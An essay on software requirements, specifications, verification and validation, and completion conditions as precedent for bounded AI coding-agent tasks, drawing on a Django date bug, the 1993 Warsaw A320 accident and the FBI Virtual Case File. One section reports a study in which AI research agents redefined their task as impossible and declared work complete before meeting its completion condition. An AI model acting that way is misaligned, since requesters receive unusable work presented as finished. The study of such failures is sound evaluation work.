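# Software requirements and definitions of done as precedent for bounded AI tasks

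## What it means to specify when a task is finished

People who assign work to others need a way to tell when it is finished. For decades, software engineers have tried to define this in advance by writing down what a program must do, building tests to check it and, in a few fields, proving mathematically that the program does it. These methods have a mixed record, since programs have passed their checks and still failed the people who ordered them. It is again a practical question how well the methods worked among humans, because they now guide coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and decide for themselves when a software task is finished.

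### One date bug, from request to acceptance

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, in one line, to fix a bug that makes dates with two-digit years come out wrong. The bug is real, and people once fixed it by hand, with every step public. Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes a function that reads the dates web programs send one another. One old date format has only two digits for the year. Jensen (2017), in *django.utils.http.parse_http_date two digit year check is incorrect*, reported that the function read 00 to 69 as 2000 to 2069 and 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999, whatever the current year was.

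The request is based on a *requirement*, a condition in the world that someone wants a system or a piece of work to bring about or maintain. Here the requirement is roughly that a web program should take a date to mean what its sender meant. Nobody can program that directly, since the software receives only the last two digits of the year. A programmer needs a *specification*, a description of how a system must behave when it interacts with its surroundings, precise enough to build from and check against. A specification for two-digit years already existed in RFC 7231, at the time the public standard for messages between browsers and servers. It required software to interpret a date that appears to be more than 50 years in the future as being in the most recent past year with the same last two digits.

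The rule satisfies the requirement only if the computer's clock is roughly right and nobody sends a two-digit date that really is sixty years ahead. Engineers call these *domain assumptions*, claims about the program's surroundings that must be true for a program that meets its specification to satisfy the requirement.

These distinctions go back to a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose definitions appear in *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary. Requirements and specifications both describe how we would like things to be, while domain assumptions describe how things are with or without the machine. A specification differs from a requirement in that programmers can implement it as it stands. Common usage is looser. The definition from the engineering body IEEE, reproduced in Berry's lecture slides (2004), uses "requirement" for both a condition that a user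 needs and a condition that a system must meet to satisfy a contract or specification. Using one word for both obscures the troublesome case in which a program satisfies the contract but the user still lacks what they needed.

Jensen attached a patch, a proposed change to the code. The reasoning, preserved on Django's mailing list, was that the 70 in the code should have been 50. The first reviewer agreed that there was a bug but read the standard as a rule relative to the current year. In 2017 the old code was wrong about the two-digit years 68 and 69, which it placed 51 and 52 years ahead. A fixed cutoff of 50 would have corrected those two but wrongly put 50 through 66 in the past, because 2050 to 2066 were less than 50 years away and the rule leaves such dates in the future.

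Specialists had disagreed about the same rule before. When the working group for the web standard discussed an earlier wording, Julian Reschke asked, "50 years from when?" On 19 May, Smith (2009) answered that one should count from the date stamped on the message, and about four minutes later Morris (2009) answered that one should count from now.

Jensen's ticket, the page where Django's contributors tracked the work, records what followed. Alexander Vyushkov added a test that failed on the old code, a common way to demonstrate a bug. Such tests belong to a *test suite*, a collection of automated tests that each run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected answer. Reviewers asked for changes, Vyushkov ran out of time, and three more people took up the work in turn. One complaint was that the tests did not fix a year, so their results could change depending on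 when they were run. Ad Timmering made the tests use a fixed time and submitted the final version as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the shared code. Mariusz Felisiak accepted it and closed the ticket. Although the bug was labeled "easy pickings", Django's *Commit graph* dates the change to 30 September 2019, almost two years after the bug was reported.

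Even the accepted version does not quite match the standard. The tests in Django's *Fixed #28690 -- Fixed handling of two-digit years in parse_http_date()* set the clock to 6 November 2019 and expect "31-Dec-69" to be read as 2069. That date is 50 years and 55 days ahead, so on a strict reading the answer should be 1969. The new code compares only calendar years. The discrepancy is tiny, and the contributors may have noticed it and not cared, but code that followed the standard exactly would fail the test suite. Django's test file still had the same expectation in November 2025.

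Django's *test_parsing_rfc850 fails on 32bit intel platforms* reports that the test itself then overflowed on 32-bit computers, because they cannot represent a date in 2069. The test relied on a domain assumption that apparently nobody had thought to write down. In April 2020 the project changed its suite to skip the test on such machines.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines the agent as such a model running in a loop, with access to tools, that aims to complete a given goal. The agent starts with the user's request, some standing instructions, and a repository, which is the folder that holds a project's code and its history.

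*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software sends the text to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

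Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, documents a short session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again and sees all three pass. On the fourth turn it writes a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that turn contains no tool request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents the complete loop of a research prototype in only 18 lines of code, including a maximum number of iterations.

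In this basic design, then, the form of the model's answer determines when the loop ends. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user or a report of finished work. An agent that had changed the cutoff to 50 and run a test suite with no case for the year 60 would stop in the same way as one that had fixed the date bug properly.

### Who declares the work complete

A *completion condition* is the test or judgement by which someone declares a task finished, and it matters who that is. In the plain loop, the agent decides, so the user receives something that, in the words of Anthropic's guide to agent loops, the agent "believes works".

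An automatic check can determine whether a task is finished. *Phoenix* (2026) describes a system in which several agents cooperate on bug reports. One of them writes a small test that should fail on the unmodified code, as Vyushkov did. Depending on its configuration, the system counts a report as resolved when the project's tests pass, a comparison with the state before the change succeeds, and the new test passes after the fix. This rules out a patch that does nothing, but it is less reliable when the test and the patch are based on the same misreading. Someone who understood the standard as Jensen first did would write a test that expects "60" to mean 1960. The old code fails that test and Jensen's patch passes it, so the check would approve the wrong fix unless one of the project's own tests covered those years.

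Anthropic uses the term "completion condition" for /goal, a command in Claude Code. The user types a condition, and after every turn a separate model judges whether it holds. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, the check that will prove it, and anything that must not change. For the date bug, the condition might be that every test in the HTTP date file passes and no other test file has changed. Having a different model judge the work seems a real improvement, but that model cannot run commands or open files. It has only the conversation to go on, so it depends on whatever evidence the working model includes there. Users who want a firmer check can have a script run after each turn.

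Human reviewers traditionally decide whether code is ready to merge, and they make mistakes too. In the Django ticket, a contributor marked the work ready to merge, then withdrew the mark because suggested edits were still open. *The End of Code Review* (2026) claims in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection. If that is right, software will take over the reviewer's role as well, and the decision that a task is finished will depend more on the written condition.

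That leaves the requester, who seems to have the best claim because the requirement is theirs, but who may know that something is wrong without knowing what a correct result would be. In everyday use of a coding agent, the requester does have the last word. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the user checking the result by hand and writing the next prompt. The Django ticket, however, records no sign-off from the requester, Jensen, whose first idea of the fix was mistaken.

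### Bounded tasks and three ways to stop

Fixing the date bug is a *bounded task*, meaning that it has a limited scope, limited resources and a completion condition after which work stops. Anthropic's documentation gives "improve this codebase" as an example of an open-ended prompt. An agent given this prompt without limits can run for a long time. No state of the code would show that the task is finished. Software teams often write the completion condition for a single piece of work as a list of acceptance criteria. Eric Drexler's proposal to organise advanced AI as bounded services relies on tasks of broadly the same kind.

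Work on a task can stop because the result meets the completion condition, because the budget runs out, or because someone calls a halt.

Budgets for agents limit either turns or money. If the user in Anthropic's example had capped the session at two turns, the agent would have stopped after reading the files, before editing anything. The software labels this ending an error so that nobody mistakes it for success. Human projects also end this way. Vyushkov, for example, wrote that he did not expect to have time to finish.

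A person usually halts the work by typing a command to clear the goal or interrupting the program. Under /goal, the evaluating model can also halt it by returning a verdict that the condition is impossible to meet. Claude Code then ends the loop and records a failure.

One instruction often mixes these. *Loop engineering* gives the example of an instruction to raise a web page's score on a quality measure to 90 or above and to stop after five tries. When that loop ends, the user still has to find out which clause ended it. Budgets and halts are useful because they limit cost and damage, but they don't show whether the task is finished. Stopping because the result meets the condition does show this, provided the condition was a good one. The history of software can help with choosing a good condition, because requirements, tests and proofs all bear on that problem.

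### What to expect when the worker is an AI system

The people in the Django story shared a profession and a written standard with a number in it. They still disagreed about what the standard required, and the condition they settled on departs from it slightly. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter in a reference guide to software engineering, reports wide agreement that projects are "critically vulnerable" when people do the requirements work poorly, though this claim rests on professional consensus rather than measurement. If people who share a language, an office and a profession often fail to write adequate completion conditions, what should we expect when the worker is an AI system?

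One might expect unclear conditions to cause more problems with agents than with people. Human colleagues rarely work from the written condition alone. When it looks odd, as the cutoff of 50 did to the first reviewer, they ask. Agents may take the text as given and fill its gaps with guesses. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 real bug reports and feature requests, using a model to remove the important details from each. The agents did not ask about what was missing unless their instructions told them to. Qwen 3 Coder followed its routine so rigidly that the experimenters had to add a compulsory phase in which it could output only questions.

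AI systems could instead make written conditions work better than they did among people. An agent can run the whole test suite after every edit, was probably trained on the relevant standard, and can draft the missing tests. The habit of not asking also seems changeable. When the experimenters made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports. Both halves of that experiment call for some caution, because the stripped reports were vaguer than most real ones, the simulated user could answer from the complete original, which a real requester may not have, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

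The appendix to the same study includes what looks like the Django bug, a fixed cutoff of 70 for two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder, given only the stripped version, recalled several conventions, including a fixed window and a sliding 50-year one. Without exploring much of the code, it identified the cutoff as the fault and wrote a correct fix. Its recall of these conventions may have made up for the missing sentence, but several of them were incompatible, and it did not ask which one the project required.

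## Verification and validation: meeting the specification and meeting the need

Qwen 3 Coder's fix for the date bug could pass one kind of check and fail another. *Verification* means checking that the work meets its specification, in this case by comparing the code with the rule in the web standard. *Validation* means checking that the work meets the need that led someone to ask for it, in this case by finding out whether websites running the code now read dates as their senders meant them.

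Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, expressed the difference as two questions, which still appear in textbooks such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?", and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" These are easy to remember but leave "right" undefined. The teaching slides *A Framework for Test and Analysis* more plainly define verification as confirming that a product meets identified specifications, and validation as confirming that it serves its intended use.

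In a textbook chapter on testing, Pezze and Young describe verification as comparing descriptions with one another and with the code, and validation as comparing a description or the finished program with what people actually need. In the Django fix, the code agrees with Django's tests, but the tests differ slightly from the standard. None of these documents shows whether the 50-year rule matches what senders mean by a two-digit year. Calling the fix "verified" is therefore incomplete without saying what it was verified against.

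### The formula that connects a program to a need

Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper also explains how requirements, specifications and domain assumptions fit together. Zave writes on her website that this framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. If she is right, people who write completion conditions can use the framework to tell when their own work is complete.

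Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, states the condition in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

R stands for the requirement, E for the domain assumptions and S for the specification. The assumptions have to describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running, which is hard to predict when people change their habits in response to it. The specification covers only events and states that the machine and its surroundings share, such as a key press or the switching of a motor. The comma joins E and S as premises, and the symbol ⊢, called a turnstile, means that R follows from them by logic alone.

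Jackson distinguishes this from the weaker claim that R happens to be true whenever E and S are, written E ∧ S ⇒ R. The weaker claim could hold because of an unstated fact, for instance that no one ever sends a two-digit date sixty years ahead. The turnstile requires such a fact to be stated in E, where someone can question it.

His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button. The program sets the motor's direction to "up", switches it on, waits until the sensor at that floor comes on, and switches the motor off. Showing that this is enough requires facts about the lift. The car rises when the motor runs upwards, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the brake let the car travel 12 inches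 instead, the same program would stop it almost four inches above the floor and would still pass a check against its specification.

Some requirements have no adequate S. Suppose the customer also wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is clear, but an ordinary lift cannot tell which passenger pressed which button. Jackson concludes that no program could meet the requirement and that somebody would have to change the lift. An AI system given such a task would have to report this rather than keep trying.

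### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson used the accident as an example, and in his simplified version the argument has these parts:

- R: the pilots can use reverse thrust, which turns the engines' push against the direction of travel, exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
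- S: the computer permits reverse thrust exactly when it receives pulses from sensors on the wheels.
- E: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The deduction is valid. S links permission to pulses, and E links pulses to turning wheels and turning wheels to movement on the runway, so together they link permission to movement on the runway. But on a wet runway an aircraft can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water while its wheels hardly turn. The last part of E is then false, and a computer that follows S perfectly will block reverse thrust while the aircraft is running out of runway.

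According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers in fact required the aircraft's weight to have compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took at least 6,300 kilograms on each. Wheel signals played no part in releasing them. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed, but the commission's account is inconsistent about the speed they needed.

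The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. The pilot banked right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down alone, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight. The recorders registered the left gear on the ground nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds after that. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop at the average deceleration it achieved.

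The aircraft aquaplaned, probably from the start of the landing run, and this lengthened the distance it needed to stop. The reversers stayed locked for a different reason, the mistaken assumption that an aircraft that has landed presses down on both landing gear legs.

According to *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software had operated according to its specification. This fits the commission's evidence, since the aircraft was serviceable and the braking logic would produce the delay that the recorders showed. The commission named the crew's decisions, rather than a false assumption in the software, as the cause of the crash, but it found that the design of the braking logic had affected the crew's actions. The crew could have broken off the landing and tried again.

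Whether the assumption was false depends on what "landed" means. One could argue that the aircraft had not landed yet, because one leg was pressed down and the other was barely touching. On that reading the assumption held and the requirement was at fault, because the pilots needed to brake in a situation where the designers had decided they must not. The designers had a good reason, since reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic. In a 1997 paper, Jackson warns about everyday words like this, asking whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would change what the system is for, but not how it detects a landing.

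### Where the argument can break, and who can tell

The requirement must hold if the deduction is valid, the assumptions are true, and the program meets its specification. If the deduction is valid but the customer doesn't get what they needed, then either the program missed its specification, an assumption was false, or the stated requirement was not what the customer wanted. *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture* (Jackson, 2004) lists these among the ways a system can let people down, along with a mistake in writing the specification. When the specification is mistaken, R doesn't follow from E and S, and a careful reader can discover this on paper before anyone writes code.

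If a coding agent fixes the same date bug, it can test whether the code meets the 50-year rule, and the project's own machines can repeat the test before anyone merges the change. Neither check needs the requester to be present. A mathematical proof that the code obeys the rule would make this kind of check about as strong as it can be, but it would not show whether the assumptions or the requirement were right.

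The assumptions are harder for the agent to check, because it sees the repository but usually not the computers on which the code will run. It can list them with little effort. Whoever runs the website has to find out whether they are true, and often can do so only once the software is in use, as with the 32-bit computers on which Django's test failed. An assumption also failed in service, with far worse results, on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software relied on a single faulty sensor. No one can complete such a list, because, as Jackson points out, any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions.

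The requester, or the people they represent, decide whether the requirement is the right one. They can settle some of this before the work starts if the agent asks them questions, but much of it becomes clear only when they see a result. The check that a machine can do alone comes first and takes the least effort, so an agent can report success before anyone has looked at the other two checks.

### Research papers judged by the people who knew the question

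Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated technical execution from usefulness more sharply than most tests of AI systems do. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, and gave it to an agent without the paper. The researchers who had written each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The advantage of this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, is that the judges had spent months on the question and the agent could not look up their answer.

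One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to design a detector for changes in the character of the data that a certain kind of model receives. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web.

The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in to patch a fault in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for more readable prose. The experimenters had polled 11 collaborators beforehand, and 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

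The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experimental choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The experimenters found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every number. The papers were therefore largely honest, but their experiments did not answer the question.

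In the formula's terms, the detector agent changed R, the requirement. Its task was to design a detector, but it discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their set-up encouraged this, because the agent had to write a paper and had no way to abstain. But the agent had more than a hundred hours left and never went back to look for another approach.

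Each agent could request reviews from another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded to its criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with less than half of the model budget spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, although it had not met its completion condition or used up its budget.

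The agents had some verification failures as well as validation failures, because they broke written rules that a script could have checked. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at the conference, though cutting a page would not have got either accepted. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, had answered the same question in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. However, they have released the reviews, and in a repeat of the detector task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same ways, although it overspent where the other agents had underspent.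 They plan further runs with stronger models. For now, the result is decent evidence that an agent can carry out every technical step of a task and still return something its requester cannot use, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Is validation just verification against a better specification?

A sceptic could reply that the agents had a poor specification. Nguyen wanted conclusions that followed from the experiments, and Africa wanted a principled choice of what to measure. If those demands were added to the task, the next agent could check its paper against them. On this view, validation is just verification against requirements that nobody has properly written down yet.

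The line between verification and validation is not always clear. According to the lecture slides *Unification of Verification and Validation Methods* (2005), which of the two a check belongs to "Depends on the property". Whether a lift comes "soon" is a matter of validation, because passengers have to judge it, but whether it comes within 30 seconds can be verified with a stopwatch. Official definitions also blur the line. One from the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for rating software organisations, defines validation as finding out whether software satisfies "specified requirements" (reproduced in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*). In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call the entailment the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", although checking a deduction is a formal activity of the kind usually associated with verification.

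Somebody has to choose the 30-second limit, and may choose wrongly. If passengers give up and take the stairs after 20 seconds, a lift that always arrives in 29 meets the specification but not their need. Changing the limit to 20 seconds raises the same doubt about the new number. Each improved specification is another description, and comparing descriptions with one another doesn't check them against what passengers need.

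The difficulty remains when a specification is written in mathematical notation. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, every basic formal term that refers to the world needs a designation, which the University of Waterloo glossary defines as an informal description of what the term means. A formal statement about aircraft that have "landed" thus depends on an ordinary-language sentence about what counts as landing, and on people understanding that sentence in the same way. Zave and Nelson hold that validation must stay at least partly informal, because part of validation is checking whether a formal model means what the people using it think it means. They add that formal analysis can help a great deal, for example by showing people consequences of a model that they had not foreseen.

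The personas and detector papers give the sceptic some support, since the AI reviewers, working from a written form, raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But the reviewers listed the damaging faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal. The reviewers' usual verdict was "Weak Reject", milder than either expert's. Perhaps a better form would include the right weight for each kind of fault. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell how well the AI reviewers judge quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored just as well. Finding out would require testing the reviewers on good papers too, with experts to identify which papers were good.

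## How often requirements fail, and how good the evidence is

Nguyen and Africa knew what they wanted from a research paper but never told the agents in writing. Software teams have long had the same trouble with human workers, and researchers have tried to measure how common it is. Good evidence shows that requirements problems are common and sometimes ruin projects. The exact figures people quote, such as the share of software projects that fail or how many times more a late correction costs, are much less reliable.

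### Incomplete, misunderstood and changing requirements

A requirement is *incomplete* when it leaves out something the people building the system need to know. For instance, the early wording of the rule on two-digit years did not make clear which year to count the 50 years from. A requirement is *misunderstood* when it includes the necessary words but a reader takes them to mean something else, as Jensen did when he turned a rule that moves with the current year into a fixed cutoff.

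A *changing* requirement stops matching the need while the work is going on. A project manager at an insurance company told the Standish Group, a consultancy, about a program that arrived two years late: "We delivered an application the user didn't need." The company had stopped selling the product more than a year before.

A changed requirement can be hard to tell apart from a missed one. If a new manager joins a project in its last month and asks for a feature nobody has mentioned, the developers will probably call it a change, while the manager may think the feature was always necessary and somebody should have asked. A survey will count the event under whichever heading the respondent chooses.

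### What practitioners report

The broadest survey evidence comes from Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE), a series of surveys that began in 2012. In a 2016 paper of the same name, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues analysed the 2014–15 round, which 228 organisations in ten countries completed. One person usually answered for each organisation. Respondents chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and could then mark any of the five as a major cause of project failure.

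Respondents chose incomplete or hidden requirements most often (109, or 48%), while 76 (33%) chose changing goals or requirements. No item on the list corresponds exactly to misunderstood requirements. The closest is requirements too abstract to have a single interpretation, which 76 respondents chose. Poor communication with the customer, which can cause misunderstandings, was chosen by 93.

Respondents judged changing requirements to be more damaging than incomplete ones when they occurred. Of those who chose changing requirements, 51% also marked them as a major cause of failure, compared with 39% for incomplete requirements.

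Agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and revise their plans often, don't seem to have eliminated the problem of incomplete requirements. Among large companies, 44% of the agile ones and 47% of those that planned everything in advance reported incomplete requirements as a critical problem. For small companies, the figures were 60% and 64%. Each group had between 11 and 39 members, so these small differences between agile and other companies mean little.

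None of these percentages is a failure rate. They give the share of respondents who ranked a problem among their five worst, and a company that met one hidden requirement in a decade could have ticked the same box as a company that met one every week. The format also guarantees that some requirements problem will come out on top, because respondents had nothing else to choose from. (The question about project failure is more informative in this respect, since nobody had to mark anything.)

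The numbers also depend on who took part. Brazil supplied 74 of the 228 organisations. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports the Brazilian results separately, with incomplete requirements and overly abstract ones tied at 31 mentions each, or 42%. Excluding Brazil, the figures for the other nine countries are about 51% for incomplete requirements and 29% for overly abstract ones. Incomplete requirements are near the top either way, but I would not put much weight on the differences between 42%, 48% and 51%.

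### Errors in spacecraft software

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors that engineers had found in the software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, rather than opinions collected by survey. The engineers found these errors late in development, during integration and system testing. A summary with almost the same title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), reports 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo, meaning errors with "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". These totals include safety-related errors of every origin, not only bad requirements. According to the summary, the process also worked in one sense, since the engineers caught the errors before the software went into use.

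Testing does not catch every gap in the requirements, though. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers keep discovering requirements for a spacecraft's software after it has entered service. They object to the common phrase "requirements elicitation" because it suggests that a good enough process could reveal all the requirements early.

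### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In June 2001 the FBI hired a contractor, SAIC, to modernise the software its agents used for investigations. The first plan included a web interface for the bureau's obsolete case system. After the attacks of 11 September the FBI decided that this would no longer meet its needs and asked for a new system, the Virtual Case File, which would replace paper files with electronic ones that agents across the country could search and share. FBI staff and contractors worked out the new concept in joint sessions between January and June 2002. The FBI was also trying to finish sooner than it had first planned.

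The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) reports that SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003, on the accelerated schedule, but the FBI refused it because it did not work as a complete system and did not meet the requirements. FBI officials listed 17 issues that SAIC had to resolve before the bureau could use the software. According to FBI staff, all 17 were resolved by 7 March 2004, but a great deal of work remained, including on security and records management. Resolving every issue on what looked like a list of completion conditions did not give the FBI a usable case system.

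By the end of 2004 SAIC had supplied a prototype for testing electronic document approval. Approved documents still went into the old case system, and the FBI still kept paper files. The expected cost had risen from $119.2 million to $170 million. Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005) reported an FBI official's estimate that one-tenth of the planned system was complete. The FBI abandoned the project in March 2005 and announced a replacement called Sentinel.

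The auditors listed "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements" first among eight causes, which also included weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and a lack of management continuity. At the time of the audit, the project still had no final requirements. One case can't show how much each cause contributed, but better contracts or schedules alone probably couldn't have rescued a system whose purpose nobody had settled.

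The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI freeze the critical requirements before signing another contract. This is sensible advice for a contractor who needs a fixed target, but frozen requirements can become outdated. If the FBI had frozen its requirements in the summer of 2001, SAIC might have delivered a web interface to a case system that the bureau no longer wanted to keep.

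### The dispute over the CHAOS figures

People often cite the Standish Group's *Chaos Report* (2014), a reissue of a 1994 report, for software failure rates. Standish surveyed 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications. It classed 16.2% of projects as successful, meaning they finished on time and on budget with every feature first specified. Another 52.7% were "challenged", meaning late, over budget and short of features, and companies had cancelled the remaining 31.1%.

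Executives cited incomplete requirements most often as a reason for cancellation, but these made up only 13.1% of responses, just ahead of a lack of user involvement at 12.4%. Changing requirements made up another 8.7%. Even if the report's figures are right, incomplete and changing requirements together make up only 21.8% of the reasons given.

The most disputed figure is an average cost overrun of 189%, which Standish described in several incompatible ways. A project that costs 189% of its estimate is 89% over budget, while one with a 189% overrun costs nearly three times its estimate. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) examined 50 web documents that quoted the figure and found that half used the higher reading and half the lower.

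Standish's table supports the lower reading. According to the report's text, "almost a third" of the projects had overruns of 150 to 200%, but the table has only 10.2% between 101 and 200%. It has 29.6% between 51 and 100%, and a project in that range costs 151 to 200% of its estimate, so the text seems to use "overrun" to mean total cost. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from the table and also got a figure close to 89%.

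Even 89% is far above the 33 or 34% that Jørgensen and Moløkken found in three other North American surveys from 1984 to 1992. The way Standish chose its projects might explain the gap. Standish later wrote that it had asked executives "to share failure stories", which is a poor way to find out how often projects succeed. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it selected projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving its business away. They concede that they have not proved the 1994 figure wrong, but argue that nobody outside Standish can check it.

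Standish's later results make the early ones look stranger. The average overrun it reported fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 45% in 2000. Companies seem unlikely to have halved their overruns in two years, even if they got better at estimating. According to InfoQ, the change between 1994 and 1996 worried Standish's founder too, and the company held back the 1996 survey while it investigated.

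Eveleens and Verhoef raised a different objection in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). They applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened. The definitions compare a project with its own first estimate, so a manager who doubles every estimate will appear to succeed more often without building anything better. Eveleens and Verhoef conclude that an average over many organisations is meaningless when nobody knows how optimistic or cautious each one's estimates are.

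Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60 to 80% of projects do exceed their planned effort or schedule, typically by 30 to 40%. Exaggerating overruns is harmful because it makes bad results look normal. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, which a report excused by saying the industry average was worse.

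### What a late correction costs

Many engineers believe that a requirements mistake costs far more to correct the later someone finds it. The reasoning is plausible, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, dozens of wrong tests and several wrong pages in the manual. If someone spots the mistake before programming starts, they only have to change the sentence.

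Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the numbers attached to this belief. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. Boehm combined data from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His curve for large projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery, while the one for small projects is much flatter. The underlying data points are not available for reanalysis.

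Later authors made the evidence look broader than it was. Menzies and colleagues examined a table in a NASA paper that listed nine sets of figures as though they came from studies of real costs. Only the set from Boehm's book rested on real project data. Four were invented examples, and the source for the steepest series, which rose from 1 to 1,000, gave no data. Some independent evidence supports the belief that late repairs cost more, including a report of steeply rising repair costs at the telecoms company Nortel. But at NASA's Johnson centre, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours later on.

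Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each error arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each block of repair work by the number of errors it removed. For errors that arose in the requirements, they got these times:

| Phase in which developers fixed the error | Median time (minutes) | Time within which they fixed 90% (minutes) |
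|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Testing of single parts | 10 | 40 |
| Testing of combined parts | 33 | 95 |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

Times increase two- to threefold in the last two rows, far less than a hundredfold. Menzies and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of these phases. The only significant increase in their data was for errors made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in tests of individual parts.

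A non-significant result doesn't show that repair times are equal. Those for requirements errors in whole-system testing varied widely, with the middle half spanning 108 minutes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. The sample was also favourable, since half the projects lasted about two months or less and all used the Team Software Process, which has frequent reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Boehm's own flatter curve for small projects would predict a modest increase here.

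More importantly, the data from the 171 projects stop before delivery, so they can't test the popular version of the claim, which is about errors found once people are using the software. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases well before delivery, and that those increases did not appear in the 171 projects. They suggest that modern programming tools, which make code much easier to rearrange, may have reduced the cost of late changes since the 1970s.

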